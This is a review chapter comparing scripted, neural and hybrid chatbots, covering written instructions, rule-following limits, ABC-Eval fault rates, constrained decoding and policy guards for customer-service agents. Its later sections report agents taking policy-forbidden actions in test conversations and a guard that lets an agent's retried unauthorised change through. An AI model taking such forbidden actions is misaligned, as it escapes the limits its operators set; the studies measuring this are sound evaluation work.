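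Madotto and colleagues give an example in which a person describes putting up a Christmas tree and colourful lights. When the required style was negative, reweighting produced a reply that explained a made-up word, "ecoreneive". The adapter produced "That sounds like the absolute most boring thing. EVER.", which is fluent but an odd reply in that conversation. They also found that adapters relied on a few words such as "horrible" and "terrible", which didn't always fit the conversation, and that strong PPLM settings made replies less fluent.

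The claim that fluency survived is roughly right for the adapters, if fluency means natural wording, but wrong for reweighting, as the paper acknowledges. The experiments don't establish that responses stayed relevant.

### Written instructions

Users and developers now mostly steer chat models by telling them what to do. For example, a developer might put "Be warm, keep replies under 50 words and never discuss other restaurants" in the input before the conversation. Like the rest of the input, this instruction affects the probability of each following word, while the model's parameters and calculation stay the same.

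This works because developers train the pretrained model on instructions paired with good answers, and then often reward the answers that people prefer. Kutomanov (2026) recounts in *Instruction Capacity* that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, which was trained this way and had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many.

An instruction is much like a control token, except that developers don't have to choose the labels before training. They can ask for a combination that nobody labelled, such as a polite refusal in the style of a weather forecast, but they lose numerical control. The chatbot in See and colleagues' experiment had a setting that could make it ask questions in 66% of its messages, while the instruction "ask questions fairly often" doesn't specify a rate.

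Researchers can also train a model to follow numbers in its instructions. *F-Actor* (Züfle, Klejch and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. Its written instructions set the topic, who speaks first, and exactly how many times the model should interrupt or make sounds of agreement while the other speaker talks. The model learned from about 2,000 hours of synthetic conversations in which these events were labelled, which combines written instructions with the older method of labelled training.

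### What instructions cost current models

In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless instructions make models worse at solving problems. They collected problems that a model had solved. From each correct answer, they extracted five requirements that the answer already met, one each for method, length, style, keywords and structure. They then gave the model the same problem with these requirements added. A model that repeated its first answer would score 100%.

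| Model | Maths | Questions needing several facts | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.8% | 77.4% | 90.1% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.5% | 73.0% | 86.6% | 81.4% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.7% | 74.5% | 74.8% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% | 76.3% |

The loss of accuracy in maths was small for the best of these models, all from 2025, and larger elsewhere. Being good at following instructions didn't prevent such losses. GPT-4.1 mini scored 90.9% on a standard test of instruction-following but could solve again only half of the coding problems it had originally solved. The coding results need some caution because the paper gives five of these six models the same original coding accuracy, 77.1%, which may be an error.

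The measure also exaggerates the harm. It includes only problems that the model solved the first time, so it counts new failures but not new successes. If adding requirements made a model fail 5% of its problems and solve just as many that it had failed before, the score would still fall.

As a check, Qi and colleagues reworded maths problems to match the length of the versions with requirements, without adding any requirements. Six smaller models solved an average of 94.6% of the problems again after this rewording, compared with 89.4% when they had to meet the five requirements. About half of the apparent loss in maths performance therefore came from the rewording alone. The researchers call that part negligible, which is hard to accept when it is about as large as the loss from adding the requirements.

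Having any requirement at all mattered more than how many there were. With a single requirement, the smaller models kept between 77% and 85% of their successes, depending on its type, and with all five they kept about 73%. Length and keyword requirements reduced success the most, and structure requirements reduced it the least. Telling the model to put the correct solution first and the requirements second made little difference.

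Qi and colleagues found two common kinds of failure. Either the model reasoned badly, or it found the right solution but left out something such as the units, so automatic marking could reject an answer that a person would accept. The model also attended more to the requirements in failed answers, especially towards the end. The researchers suggest that the requirements distract the model, but a model that is already going wrong might also attend to them more.

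A format can do much more damage in particular cases. Kutomanov's review describes a 2026 study by Mittal in which one model's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 93% to 27% when its answer had to take a required form. A drop this large is not typical, but it is a good reason to test a format on the actual task before using it.

### How many rules can a model follow at once?

Adding rules for one part of a task doesn't necessarily make a strong model worse at following the rules for other parts. *LIFT* (2026) kept the number of rules for each section of a document fixed while adding rules for other sections. At each step, compliance fell by 5.5% for the small GPT-5 nano, by 1.5% for GPT-5.5, and hardly at all for Kimi K3. The test did not measure the quality of the writing.

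Following every rule at once is much harder than following any one of them. In a study by Eliav that Kutomanov cites, the share of answers that broke no rules fell almost to zero by 80 rules for all five models tested, regardless of how the researchers presented the rules. This can happen even when a model follows each rule reliably. If it followed each rule 95% of the time and its failures were independent, it would follow all the rules 60% of the time with ten rules, but only 1.7% of the time with 80 (0.95⁸⁰).

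Kutomanov tried to measure how many rules a model can follow, separately from how difficult the task is. Each rule told GPT-4o mini, an older model, to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could follow 37 or 38 rules with 95% of the replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. Rules for a conversation are less uniform, so a restaurant can't assume its bot will follow 37 of them. Some instructions also lose their effect as the conversation goes on.

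Compliance also depends on the kind of rule. When Mittal gave models formatting rules together with increasingly difficult tasks, compliance with rules about the end of the answer fell by as much as 50%, while compliance with bans hardly changed. But a ban on a particular word is easy to keep because the model only has to avoid writing it, whereas a ban on quoting prices that aren't on the menu also requires the model to get the menu right.

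## How do scripted and neural systems compare when people test both?

The fairest comparisons of scripted and neural systems have the same users or judges test both, and the results depend on the task. In tests from 2020 and 2021, systems that were mostly scripted beat neural ones at recommending films and at helping people find restaurants and trains. At small talk, a prize-winning scripted bot and three neural bots made many of the same mistakes. In a 2025 test, people rated a scripted training agent higher when it also had a language model.

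### Small talk with four chatbots

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, had 46 students hold 400 text conversations with four chatbots, 100 with each. The students could talk about anything. Conversations averaged about 30 turns, around 15 of them by the bot.

The scripted bot was Emora, the state-machine system that won the Alexa Prize in 2020. The other three were neural. Blender-Decode is a version of BlenderBot with a second model that picks the candidate reply least likely to contradict the bot's earlier ones. Blender2, BlenderBot's successor, had 3 billion parameters and ran without internet search because searching made it too slow. BART-FiD-RAG is the chatbot from Shuster and colleagues' study that uses a Wikipedia retriever.

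Most studies of this kind ask judges to rate a whole conversation. Finch and colleagues wanted to know what each bot did wrong, so they developed a method called ABC-Eval:

1. An annotator reads the definition of a behaviour, such as contradicting something the bot said earlier, and marks three practice conversations. Anyone who makes too many mistakes on the third can't take part.
2. The annotator goes through a real conversation and gives every reply from the bot a 1 if it shows the behaviour and a 0 if it doesn't.
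3. The bot's rate for that behaviour is the share of its replies with a 1.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (Finch, Paek and Choi, 2023) includes a short conversation in which the first of the bot's three replies is marked as stating a false fact and the third as contradicting an earlier reply. In a pilot conversation with Blender2, the bot told a churchgoer that it hadn't been to church in a long time, then said in its next reply that it had probably never been to a service. That second reply would also be marked as a self-contradiction.

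The table shows how common the main faults were. The last column shows how many of the six possible pairs of the four bots had rates that differed by more than chance would easily explain, in a test that used 32 conversations per bot.

| Fault | Share of replies | Pairs that differed |
|---|---|---|
| States a false fact | under 1% for Blender2 | 6 of 6 |
| Contradicts itself | about 5% | 5 of 6 |
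| Contradicts or misremembers the user | about 5% | 1 of 6 |
| Ignores what the user just said | about 10% | 2 of 6 |
| Brings up something irrelevant | 10–20% | 2 of 6 |
| Contradicts common sense | 15–20% | 2 of 6 |

These results fit the claimed trade-off poorly. The three neural bots' rates of false facts differed from one another as well as from Emora's, but they should have been similar to one another if neural design were the main cause. Blender2's rate was very low even without search.

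That low rate covers all of Blender2's replies, but only about 20% of them used factual knowledge correctly, so the error rate among replies that stated facts could have been as high as 5%. The annotators also counted only errors of encyclopaedic or expert knowledge. They didn't count it as a false fact when Blender2 told a student it was thinking of going to the beach, although Dziri and colleagues would have called that a hallucination.

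Misremembering the user is the error closest to context forgetting, and the scripted bot had no clear advantage in avoiding it. Finch and colleagues had claimed in 2021 that well-designed rules prevent forgetting. They warn that the four bots' similar rates of this error may be a coincidence, since other chatbots could differ more.

The results for relevance fit the claim a little better. Finch and colleagues single out two bots, Blender2 and BART-FiD-RAG, for giving relevant replies nearly 90% of the time. Both are neural, as one would expect if scripts handle fewer kinds of input. But the third neural bot, Blender-Decode, wasn't in that group either.

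A bot with handwritten replies can still contradict common sense, because a reply that was sensible when a developer wrote it can be absurd after the wrong message. For example, the bot might reply "Great, see you on Friday!" to a customer who writes that they have broken a leg and must cancel.

At these rates, users are likely to encounter a fault in a long conversation. If a bot ignores the user in 10% of its replies and the lapses are independent, about 79% of conversations with 15 replies will contain at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁵).

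### Which chatbot did people rate higher?

Before the main study, ten students tried six candidate bots and rated each conversation from 1 to 5.

| Bot | Design | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Blender-Decode | Neural, filtered for contradictions | 4.1 |
| Blender2 | Neural | 3.8 |
| BART-FiD-RAG | Neural, with retrieval | 3.5 |
| Emora | Mostly scripted | 3.3 |
| DukeNet | Neural, with retrieval | 1.9 |
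| CEM | Neural, trained for empathy | 1.1 |

Emora came fourth, but each average comes from only 9 to 12 conversations, so its gap to the top three could be due to chance. Its lead over the bottom two is much larger. When a student asked CEM what it did for work, it answered that it was sure the student would do great. Finch and colleagues dropped CEM and DukeNet from the main study because they couldn't hold a satisfying conversation. This was reasonable, but it means the main study compared one scripted bot with neural bots that had already passed a screening.

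In the main study, ratings of overall quality clearly separated only one of the six pairs of bots. Common-sense errors, contradictions, irrelevance and misread emotions were among the best predictors of how students rated a conversation. How well a bot used factual knowledge was a poor predictor. A chatbot that invents facts may therefore do well in a preference test, especially if users don't know the right answer.

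Different judges also disagree about the same conversation. Finch, Finch and Choi (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, compared ratings of these conversations from four groups: the 46 students who had held them, 8 students who only read them, 32 crowdworkers and 3 chatbot developers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

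D_o is how much the judges disagreed, and D_e is how much they would disagree if they scored at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For overall quality, the participating students and the crowdworkers had an alpha of 0.23, so their disagreement was 77% of what random scoring would produce.

Averages over many conversations were more stable. On the 1-to-5 scale, the groups other than the developers mostly found differences of similar size between the bots. The developers found larger differences, perhaps because they knew what to look for, but there were only three of them, so it is hard to separate expertise from personal taste. When judges picked the better of two conversations instead of rating each one, the results depended more on who was judging.

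### A few dozen rules for recommending films

Scripts did better in a narrower domain. In *Conversational Recommendation based on End-to-end Learning*, Manzoor and Jannach (2021) tested two neural systems that recommend films in conversation, DeepCRS and KBRD. Both had learned from ReDial, a collection of conversations in which one person recommends films to another. KBRD could also use a database of facts about films.

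In the first of two studies, Manzoor and Jannach took 70 conversations from ReDial and had each system write a reply at every point where the human recommender had spoken. Two judges per system then decided whether each reply made sense in context. They rejected 31% of DeepCRS's replies and 42% of KBRD's, which was 36% of the 758 replies overall. They also rejected 40% of DeepCRS's film recommendations and 45% of KBRD's. One system suggested *The Secret Life of Pets*, a cartoon comedy, to someone who had enjoyed *Avengers: Infinity War*. Each system completed only 5 of the 70 conversations without a problem.

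The replies were also largely unoriginal. DeepCRS used only 46 different sentences in 399 replies, all of them from the training data with at most a change of word order. KBRD's replies were more varied, but they too mostly reproduced existing sentences. Both systems therefore worked much like a template system, reusing sentences written by people, but they had no rules for when each one was appropriate.

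Manzoor and Jannach then wrote a rule-based competitor from a few dozen if-statements. It works in four steps:

1. Keyword rules sort the user's message into one of five main types, such as a greeting, a request for a recommendation or a question.
2. If the user wants a recommendation and names a genre, the program looks for films in that genre. Otherwise it looks for films similar to the last one the user mentioned, using patterns in other people's ratings.
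3. It keeps only films among the 15% most popular in its database, and drops any that it has already recommended.
4. It picks one of a few stock sentences for that type of reply and inserts the title.

For the second study, the researchers used another 70 conversations and recruited 137 people online and among their own contacts. They kept the 58 who passed an attention check and gave consistent scores. At each of nine points in conversations, each person scored replies from all three systems from 1 (entirely meaningless) to 5 (perfectly meaningful), without knowing which system had written which reply. Two other judges counted specific types of error.

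| | DeepCRS | KBRD | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 5 | 3.07 | 3.52 | 3.77 |
| Recommended the same film again | 19 | 32 | 0 |
| Gave a broken reply or none | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Failed to answer a question properly | 18 | 13 | 15 |

The rule-based system scored higher than both KBRD and DeepCRS, but its lead over KBRD was only a quarter of a point, or about 0.19 standard deviations. People's scores for a single system varied far more than the average scores of those two systems did. Its lead over DeepCRS was about half a standard deviation.

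The error counts show more directly what the rules controlled. One line of code kept the rule-based system from repeating recommendations, while the neural systems had to learn this from examples and often failed. But the rules did no better at answering questions. When asked what a film was about, the rule-based system might reply that it hadn't seen it yet. Only one of the two judges accepted this kind of answer, so the count of 15 depends partly on the judge.

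In both studies, the three systems only supplied single replies within conversations between people, and the next message always followed the human recommender's reply, not the system's. The rule-based program therefore never had to deal with a user annoyed by its last evasive answer. Manzoor and Jannach also wrote its rules to suit the conversations in ReDial, and they don't expect the same rules to work on other subjects. They built the program to gauge how good the neural systems were, and did not recommend it as a design.

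### Changing one part of a booking system at a time

*Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) compared 16 complete task-oriented systems on the same 1,000 tasks. A typical task was to find a Japanese restaurant in the city centre and get its phone number. Many tasks combined two or three services, such as a restaurant and a train.

A program played the user. It told the system what it wanted, asked for information, and could change its request if nothing suitable was available. A conversation succeeded only if, within 20 exchanges, the system found an option that met every condition and supplied everything the user had asked for.

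The best system used BERT, a neural language model, to understand messages. It used handwritten rules for every step from there through the choice of action, then replied with a stored sentence that fitted the action. Takanobu and colleagues also tested versions with one part replaced, which gives a better idea of what each part contributed.

| System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Neural understanding, rules and stored sentences | 80.9% |
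| Same, but a learned policy chooses the action | 54.1% |
| Same, but a neural model writes the sentence | 43.0% |
| Same, but a neural model updates the dialogue state directly from the messages | 17.3–27.8% |
| One neural system for everything (TSCP) | 11.8% |
| One neural system for everything (DAMD) | 48.5% |

Much of the drop from 80.9% to 17.3–27.8% came from a mismatch between the neural trackers and the rules for choosing an action. The trackers recorded what the user wanted, such as a table at seven, but had nowhere to store what the user was doing, such as asking the system to confirm the time. The rules therefore never received that information.

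DAMD, the better of the two fully neural systems, also shows the value of explicit structure. Before replying, it writes out the dialogue state and labels for the user's and the system's actions. It completed about four times as many tasks as TSCP, which writes out only a simpler version of the state. TSCP found a suitable match 14% of the time, partly because it copied values from the user's messages without recording what kind each one was.

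The simulated user probably favoured the mostly scripted systems. It followed handwritten rules and took its sentences from a stored collection, so it was unlikely to phrase a request in an unexpected way. It also interpreted the system's replies with a model trained on the same sort of text. That model might misread many slightly odd sentences that a human would understand, so the fall to 43.0% with neural wording may exaggerate the harm to real users.

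Takanobu and colleagues also tested systems with people and found that the simulated results agreed moderately with the human ones. The large differences are therefore probably real, but the exact percentages may not hold outside the simulation. Systems of all types did much worse on more complex tasks.

Two dialogue-state trackers ranked differently when tested alone than when tested as part of a full system. TRADE identified the dialogue state slightly more accurately than SUMBT, but the system with TRADE completed 22.4% of tasks and the system with SUMBT completed 27.8%.

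### A language model in helpline training

The neural systems in these studies all predate ChatGPT. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) describes a more recent comparison of two versions of an agent for training people who answer a child helpline. One version is rule-based, and the other is a hybrid of a language model and a belief–desire–intention model, which is a set of rules for what a simulated character believes, wants and plans to do.

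The table shows participants' average ratings on scales that can go below zero. The last column divides each difference by the typical spread of the ratings.

| Measure | Rule-based | With language model | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like behaviour | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Natural behaviour | −0.19 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Engagement | 1.84 | 2.01 | 0.18 |
| Attitude towards the agent | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
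| Overall experience | −0.02 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

Adding the language model improved every average, mostly by modest amounts. The clearest gain was in attitude, with a 98.8% probability that the version with the language model was better. Both versions still did badly against a reference set of other conversational agents. The version with the language model beat 25% of them, and the one without it beat 5%.

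These ratings support the claim that scripts are less natural. They don't measure how much the language model reduced control, such as how often the simulated child said something that didn't fit the training exercise. They also don't show how trainees would have rated a language model alone, because the new version kept some rules.

### Effort, model generation and choice of topic

Comparisons between systems also reflect the work that went into each one. A university team wrote Emora's scripts for a competition, while Manzoor and Jannach deliberately kept their program minimal. We can infer little from either result about how a script built with more or less work would perform. Neural systems also need human effort, though it is easier to overlook. Takanobu and colleagues' best system relied on a model trained on thousands of conversations in which people had labelled what each speaker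 wanted, and some of the neural systems it was compared with made less use of those labels.

The age of the systems also matters. DeepCRS could barely form a new sentence, a problem that no current chat model has, so a developer in 2026 can't choose a design based on its loss to a few dozen rules. Scripts also go out of date, and some of Emora's material probably had by the time the students in ABC-Eval talked to it, at least a year after the competition.

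The choice of topics can decide which system wins. Takanobu and colleagues drew their tasks from the same slots that the rules were built to fill. Manzoor and Jannach's judges saw conversations about films, in which people mostly asked for recommendations and seldom asked detailed questions. A test with many questions about plots and actors would have exposed the rules' main weakness more often. The students who talked to Emora could raise any subject, so their conversations were not limited to topics its scripts covered.

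A fairer test would give two teams the same budget, freeze both systems before collecting the test conversations, and count errors as well as preferences. Changing one part at a time, as Takanobu and colleagues did, also helps to identify causes, but a part's effect depends on the rest of the system. For example, systems using the SUMBT state tracker completed 27.8% of tasks when handwritten rules chose the action, and 40.4% when a neural model both chose the action and wrote the reply.

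## Can a hybrid system be both controllable and fluent?

A hybrid system can be both controllable and fluent in the parts of a conversation that its rules cover, provided it interprets the user's input correctly. Written rules can determine what a reply says, what the system does next, or only what it must never do. Rules that control less are quicker to write, but they leave more to the model.

### Rules that decide what a reply says

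*The Whole Truth and Nothing But the Truth* (Fang, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a reply generator built for a calendar assistant at Microsoft. Rules define every acceptable reply to a request such as "Do I have any meetings tomorrow?", and a neural model picks one.

1. A language-understanding component turns the message into a small program that looks up tomorrow's events and checks whether there are any. Fang and colleagues call this program a dataflow graph, because each step passes its result to the next.
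2. The software runs the program and keeps the result of every step.
3. Handwritten rules inspect the graph. One rule looks for a search for events on a date. If it finds one, it counts the events, takes the first, and supplies the template "I found [number] event [date]. It's [event]."
4. Further rules list the ways to fill each blank, such as "tomorrow" or the date in full. The templates and fillings together form a grammar, a compact description of every reply the rules allow.
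5. The neural model writes the reply, and at each step the software forbids every word that couldn't lead to a complete sentence in the grammar. This is constrained decoding.

The software builds a new grammar for each reply from the results of that request, so if a user asks about tomorrow's meeting, the grammar contains the actual meeting and no invented ones.

Let *h* be the reply so far and *w* a candidate for the next word. The mask *m*(*h*, *w*) is 1 if some sentence in the grammar *G* begins with *h* followed by *w*, and 0 otherwise. The probability of *w* is then

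$$p_G(w \mid h) = \frac{p(w \mid h)\,m(h, w)}{\sum_{v} p(v \mid h)\,m(h, v)}$$

where the sum covers every word *v* the model knows.

Suppose a restaurant's grammar allows two replies, "Yes, your table is at eight" and "Yes, we have you down for eight". After "Yes,", the model gives "your" a probability of 0.4 and "we" 0.1. No other word is legal, so these are rescaled to 0.8 and 0.2, and the model's probabilities determine the wording. After "your table is at", the model gives "nine" 0.5 and "eight" 0.3. The mask removes "nine", and "eight" gets a probability of 1. Softer steering could only have made "nine" less likely. Fang and colleagues' software keeps the five most probable partial replies at each step instead of sampling words. It extends them with legal words only, so it can skip the rescaling.

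Crowdworkers judged the replies to 297 calendar requests, with three people answering each question and the majority deciding.

| System | Grammatical | Relevant | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone (random choice from the grammar) | 62.3% | 90.9% | 92.3% |
| Neural model alone | 98.7% | 93.3% | 82.2% |
| Rules and neural model | 99.0% | 96.6% | 91.6% |
| Reference replies | 99.0% | 98.0% | 92.3% |

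Fang and colleagues say that the hybrid outperformed both rivals on fluency, relevance and truthfulness. More exactly, it was about as grammatical as the neural model, about as truthful as the rules-only system, and somewhat more relevant than either. That is still a very good result, since each rival was clearly worse on one measure. But the rules-only system is a weak example of rule-based design. Its rules were deliberately written to leave the wording to the model, so a random choice of wording could produce "I found 2 event on Monday". Carefully written templates would have scored far higher for grammar.

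The truthfulness scores are also quite noisy. When the researchers inspected the 23 reference replies that failed, they attributed nine failures to bad data, eight to crowdworkers' mistakes and six to tied votes. If the same noise affected every system, the neural model's real rate of false replies was closer to 11% than 18%. In one false reply, it reported a meeting at 5:00 although the calendar in its input listed 4:00. When the researchers removed the results from the input, the neural model's rate of exact matches with the reference replies fell from 47% to 27%. The hybrid's rate fell only from 56% to 54%, because the grammar still contained the facts.

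In the helpline-training agent from *Controlled Yet Natural*, the rules control content more loosely. They pick four example replies, and the language model writes something similar in the voice of a bullied child. No mask forces the model to stay close to the examples, and when no rule fits the trainee's message, the model improvises. In a small test, four coders rated the model's lines 6.30 out of 7 and the handwritten ones 6.28. The model also recognised all 14 intentions in a set of 12 messages, while the older software recognised 12 of them. People's preference for the hybrid may therefore come more from its better understanding and greater variety than from better-written lines.

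### Rules that decide the next step

Chirpy Cardinal, Stanford's Alexa Prize chatbot, used rules mainly to organise the conversation. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Chi, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) describes the version for the contest after the one Emora won. This version treats a conversation as a series of shorter ones on topics such as food, films and sport, each with its own component. Most components follow a dialogue tree, a branching script in which the user's answer decides the next node. The current component normally keeps control, but another can take over if the user changes the subject.

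Neural text appears at chosen points in the script. At some nodes, a developer wrote the start of a reply, such as "That sounds frustrating. I hope that", and a small version of BlenderBot finishes it with "she feels better soon." At others, a model fills a gap in a template using a passage about the topic. One component lets the neural model chat almost freely, but the software ends this after five turns because quality drops quickly.

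Users rated Chirpy Cardinal 3.58 out of 5 on average, which put it second of nine bots but only slightly above the 3.47 average across teams. The rating doesn't show how much the mixture helped, because there was no purely scripted or purely neural version of the same bot to compare it with. Chi and colleagues also found that longer stretches with some components, including one about aliens, were associated with higher ratings. But the bot brings up aliens only after 30 turns, when most bored users have presumably left.

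Finch and colleagues designed their 2021 chatbot to fix the faults of both older designs. It uses neural models to help parse each message, and transformation rules then turn the message into logical statements. Instead of following a script, the chatbot adds related facts from a knowledge base and applies inference rules to the statements and facts together. If a user says that *The Avengers* is their favourite film, one rule infers that they like it. A second rule holds that people like a film for a reason, and because the reason is missing, the chatbot asks, "What do you like about the Avengers?" It asks the same question if the user says "I like the Avengers" or names the film when asked for one they like. A developer writes the rules once instead of scripting each route to the question.

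Several replies may be possible at once, so the software ranks them:

$$\text{score} = 0.75 \times \text{priority} + 0.25 \times \text{salience}$$

Developers set the priority of each kind of reply, from 0.1 for one that shows little understanding to 1.0 for one that the situation requires. Salience is 1 for anything a speaker has just mentioned and falls with each turn. A reply with priority 0.7 about a fading topic (salience 0.4) scores 0.625, which beats the 0.55 for a reply with priority 0.4 about the current topic (salience 1). The bot can therefore return to a film several turns later, though it keeps only the 100 or so most salient concepts from one turn to the next.

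Finch and colleagues published examples showing that this chatbot's rules can combine flexibly, but no user evaluation to show whether people enjoyed talking to it. Its replies still came from templates, so the neural models made its understanding more flexible but not its wording.

Recent hybrids more often use a state machine to decide when to call a language model and for what. In CLARITY, the medical assistant, the model proposes five questions for the patient. The software discards any that are too similar to earlier questions, and a classifier picks the most relevant of the rest. Another classifier decides when to stop asking and suggest a specialist. Shaposhnikov and colleagues report that in the first pilot study, 80% of users found the assistant friendly, but only 18.2% found the consultation fully useful and 31% thought it asked too few questions.

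A state can also set the model's manner. Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines*, built a system for medical training in de-escalation, where each state represents a degree of dominance or warmth and selects a matching instruction for the model. The probability of moving to each state is a weighted average of four influences: the current state (0.5), the previous probabilities (0.3), the default state (0.1) and the user's behaviour (0.1). One rude message therefore changes the simulated character only slightly. The software normally picks the next state at random using these probabilities, so a developer can influence the character's behaviour but not determine it exactly.

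Sharma, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid LLM-Embedded Dialogue Agents for Learner Reflection*, kept more of the dialogue fixed. Their state machine presents children at a robotics camp with researcher-written questions about their goals and plans, in a set order. After each free-text answer, Llama-3.1-8B checks whether the child has said enough. If not, it generates a follow-up question, and the state machine moves on after at most three such attempts.

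Nine children aged 9 to 13 used the system. When one answered "coding" to a question about the day's work, the model asked for specifics, and the child wrote, "I coded my robot to move and say word problems." But only 9 of the model's 24 follow-ups drew a fuller answer. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether fixed follow-ups would have worked as well.

### Rules that only block

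The least restrictive design lets the model run the whole conversation and checks only important actions. In the default mode of *CXBench* (2026), a set of 120 simulated customer-service tasks, the model prepares a form and the software submits it only after the customer confirms the required fields. The software does not restrict how the model words its questions.

Developers could instead write the rule in the prompt, but the model then has to interpret it again in each conversation. *AgenTest* (2026) gives the example of a rule that only a reservation's owner may request changes to it. A model can make an otherwise valid change for the wrong person, and the final record will look correct.

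Current models still break written rules fairly often. Without a policy to follow, Claude Sonnet 5 took a forbidden action in more than 98% of the *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) conversations designed to provoke one. With the policy in its prompt, the rate fell to between 13% and 15%. A separate guard that checked each proposed action lowered the rate to about 8%. Compliance also varied with the wording of the rules in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026), which covers coding agents rather than chatbots. Across different wordings, Claude Sonnet 5 followed the rules between 17% and 72% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 followed them between 64% and 78% of the time.

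*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) compared a policy in the prompt with several kinds of external check. GPT-5.4 acted as an airline's agent in 50 simulated tasks, with four attempts at each. It had to refuse a forbidden change in 24 tasks and make a permitted one in the other 26.

| Control | Forbidden changes avoided | Permitted changes completed | All tasks | Tasks passed four times out of four |
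|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | 86.5% | 43.3% | 64.0% | 46.0% |
| Check in fixed code | 96.9% | 21.2% | 57.5% | 52.0% |
| Check by a second model | 100.0% | 44.2% | 71.0% | 58.0% |
| Second model following a workflow | 97.9% | 58.7% | 77.5% | 62.0% |

The code check stopped most of the remaining violations but halved the number of permitted changes that went through. It also made the results more consistent. With only a prompt, GPT-5.4 completed 43.3% of permitted changes on a single attempt but 19.2% on all four attempts. With the code check, the figures were 21.2% and 19.2%, so nearly every task had the same outcome each time. This suggests the code was repeatedly blocking the same legitimate requests. A developer can find and fix a consistent fault much more easily than an intermittent one.

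A check on actions also can't enforce a rule about the conversation that precedes them. If a restaurant's bot must ask about allergies before it suggests a dish, checking its bookings won't enforce that rule, because a suggestion is text, not a booking. Kang and colleagues prove that a perfect checker guarantees a procedure is followed only if the checker runs before every action that could be the first to break the procedure.

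Their own system, PolicyGuide, therefore follows the whole procedure. It turns the policy into a workflow graph, and after each customer message a second model identifies the next step and passes it to the agent. Code stores the position in the graph. The gain was largest in telecoms support, where the agent has to diagnose a fault, give an instruction and check the result in that order. Success on a single attempt rose there from 38.4% to 86.6%. In a stricter audit of 160 attempts, the share with both the right outcome and every required step rose from 17.5% to 56.2%. However, PolicyGuide doesn't guarantee that the agent follows the policy. The software blocks only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so the change goes through if the agent immediately tries again.

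### Where the errors go

Rules can't correct an earlier misunderstanding. In one of Fang and colleagues' examples, a speech recogniser transcribes "Sarah Smith" as "Tara Smith", and the assistant schedules a meeting with the wrong person. A reply that only confirms the booking would be true but would hide the mistake. A rule that makes every confirmation repeat the name gives the user a chance to notice. The human scores don't measure this problem, because the researchers supplied the correct program for each request.

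The grammar can also have gaps. The team's rules covered every reference reply in the data, including those in the test, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a user asks for something no rule describes. Even within the grammar, the model can choose a poor reply. When asked to find any events from last March, the hybrid answered, "Looks like it," which was true but useless. This kind of search favors short replies because their probabilities are products of fewer factors.

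In systems that use a model to choose transitions, a misjudgement sends the user to the wrong next step. Sharma and colleagues found that Llama misjudged 13 of 88 answers. In 12 of those cases it accepted an answer that was too thin, such as "because", and so missed about a third of the answers that needed a follow-up. It also told a child who had worked on the robot's "hair and your lashes" that this didn't seem to be about the day's work, although decorating the robots was part of the camp. When another child wrote "leave me alone", the system kept asking. A limit of three follow-ups eventually ended the exchange, but the system had no rule for stopping when a child refused.

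Finally, a model can write something false around a correct fact. Chi and colleagues illustrate their template-filling method with a sentence praising Keanu Reeves's acting in *The Matrix*, where the model fills the last gap with "ability to freeze time". The actor and film are right, but the ability is false. A model can also take the right step with the wrong value. In *JourneyBench*, a test of customer-support agents, models sometimes submitted a credit score of 700, copied from an example in the instructions, when the customer had said 720.

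### What the rules cost to write

In a narrow domain, rules can be quick to write. Fang and colleagues wrote the 187 rules for calendar questions in a matter of hours. With those rules and 268 training examples, the hybrid came close to a neural model trained on all 8,938. It was slightly behind on all five automatic measures, with 39% exact matches against 47%, though the researchers call the two "on par". For a second set of dialogues, about restaurants, trains and similar services, 14 rules were enough. Two of the researchers judged all 100 of the hybrid's replies faithful to the planned action, compared with 89 from a neural system.

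Open conversation takes far more work. Finch and colleagues had to write knowledge, inference rules and templates for subjects from pets to video games. Whenever they changed their logical notation, much of this material stopped working. They also had to build their own software to check hundreds or thousands of rules in under a second, and new developers found the method hard to learn.

Language models can now draft the rules. GPT-5.4 wrote PolicyGuide's workflows, which Kang and colleagues checked but did not edit. In *Beyond IVR*, the JourneyBench paper, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had a model draft ten customer-support workflows in under an hour. Five contact-centre workers reviewed them, and only four workflows satisfied all five reviewers. Most of the remaining work is therefore checking the rules, which requires people who know the business.

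### Do stronger models make the rules unnecessary?

Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, argue that they do. In one version of their experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the whole procedure in its prompt and managed the conversation itself. In the other, an orchestrator gave it the instructions for one step at a time. One model played the customer, and another scored each conversation. The table shows how often the agent failed in 200 conversations of each kind.

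| Procedure | Whole procedure in the prompt | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking (14 steps) | 11.5% | 24.0% |
| Video-call support (14 steps) | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| Insurance claims (55 steps) | 5.0% | 17.0% |

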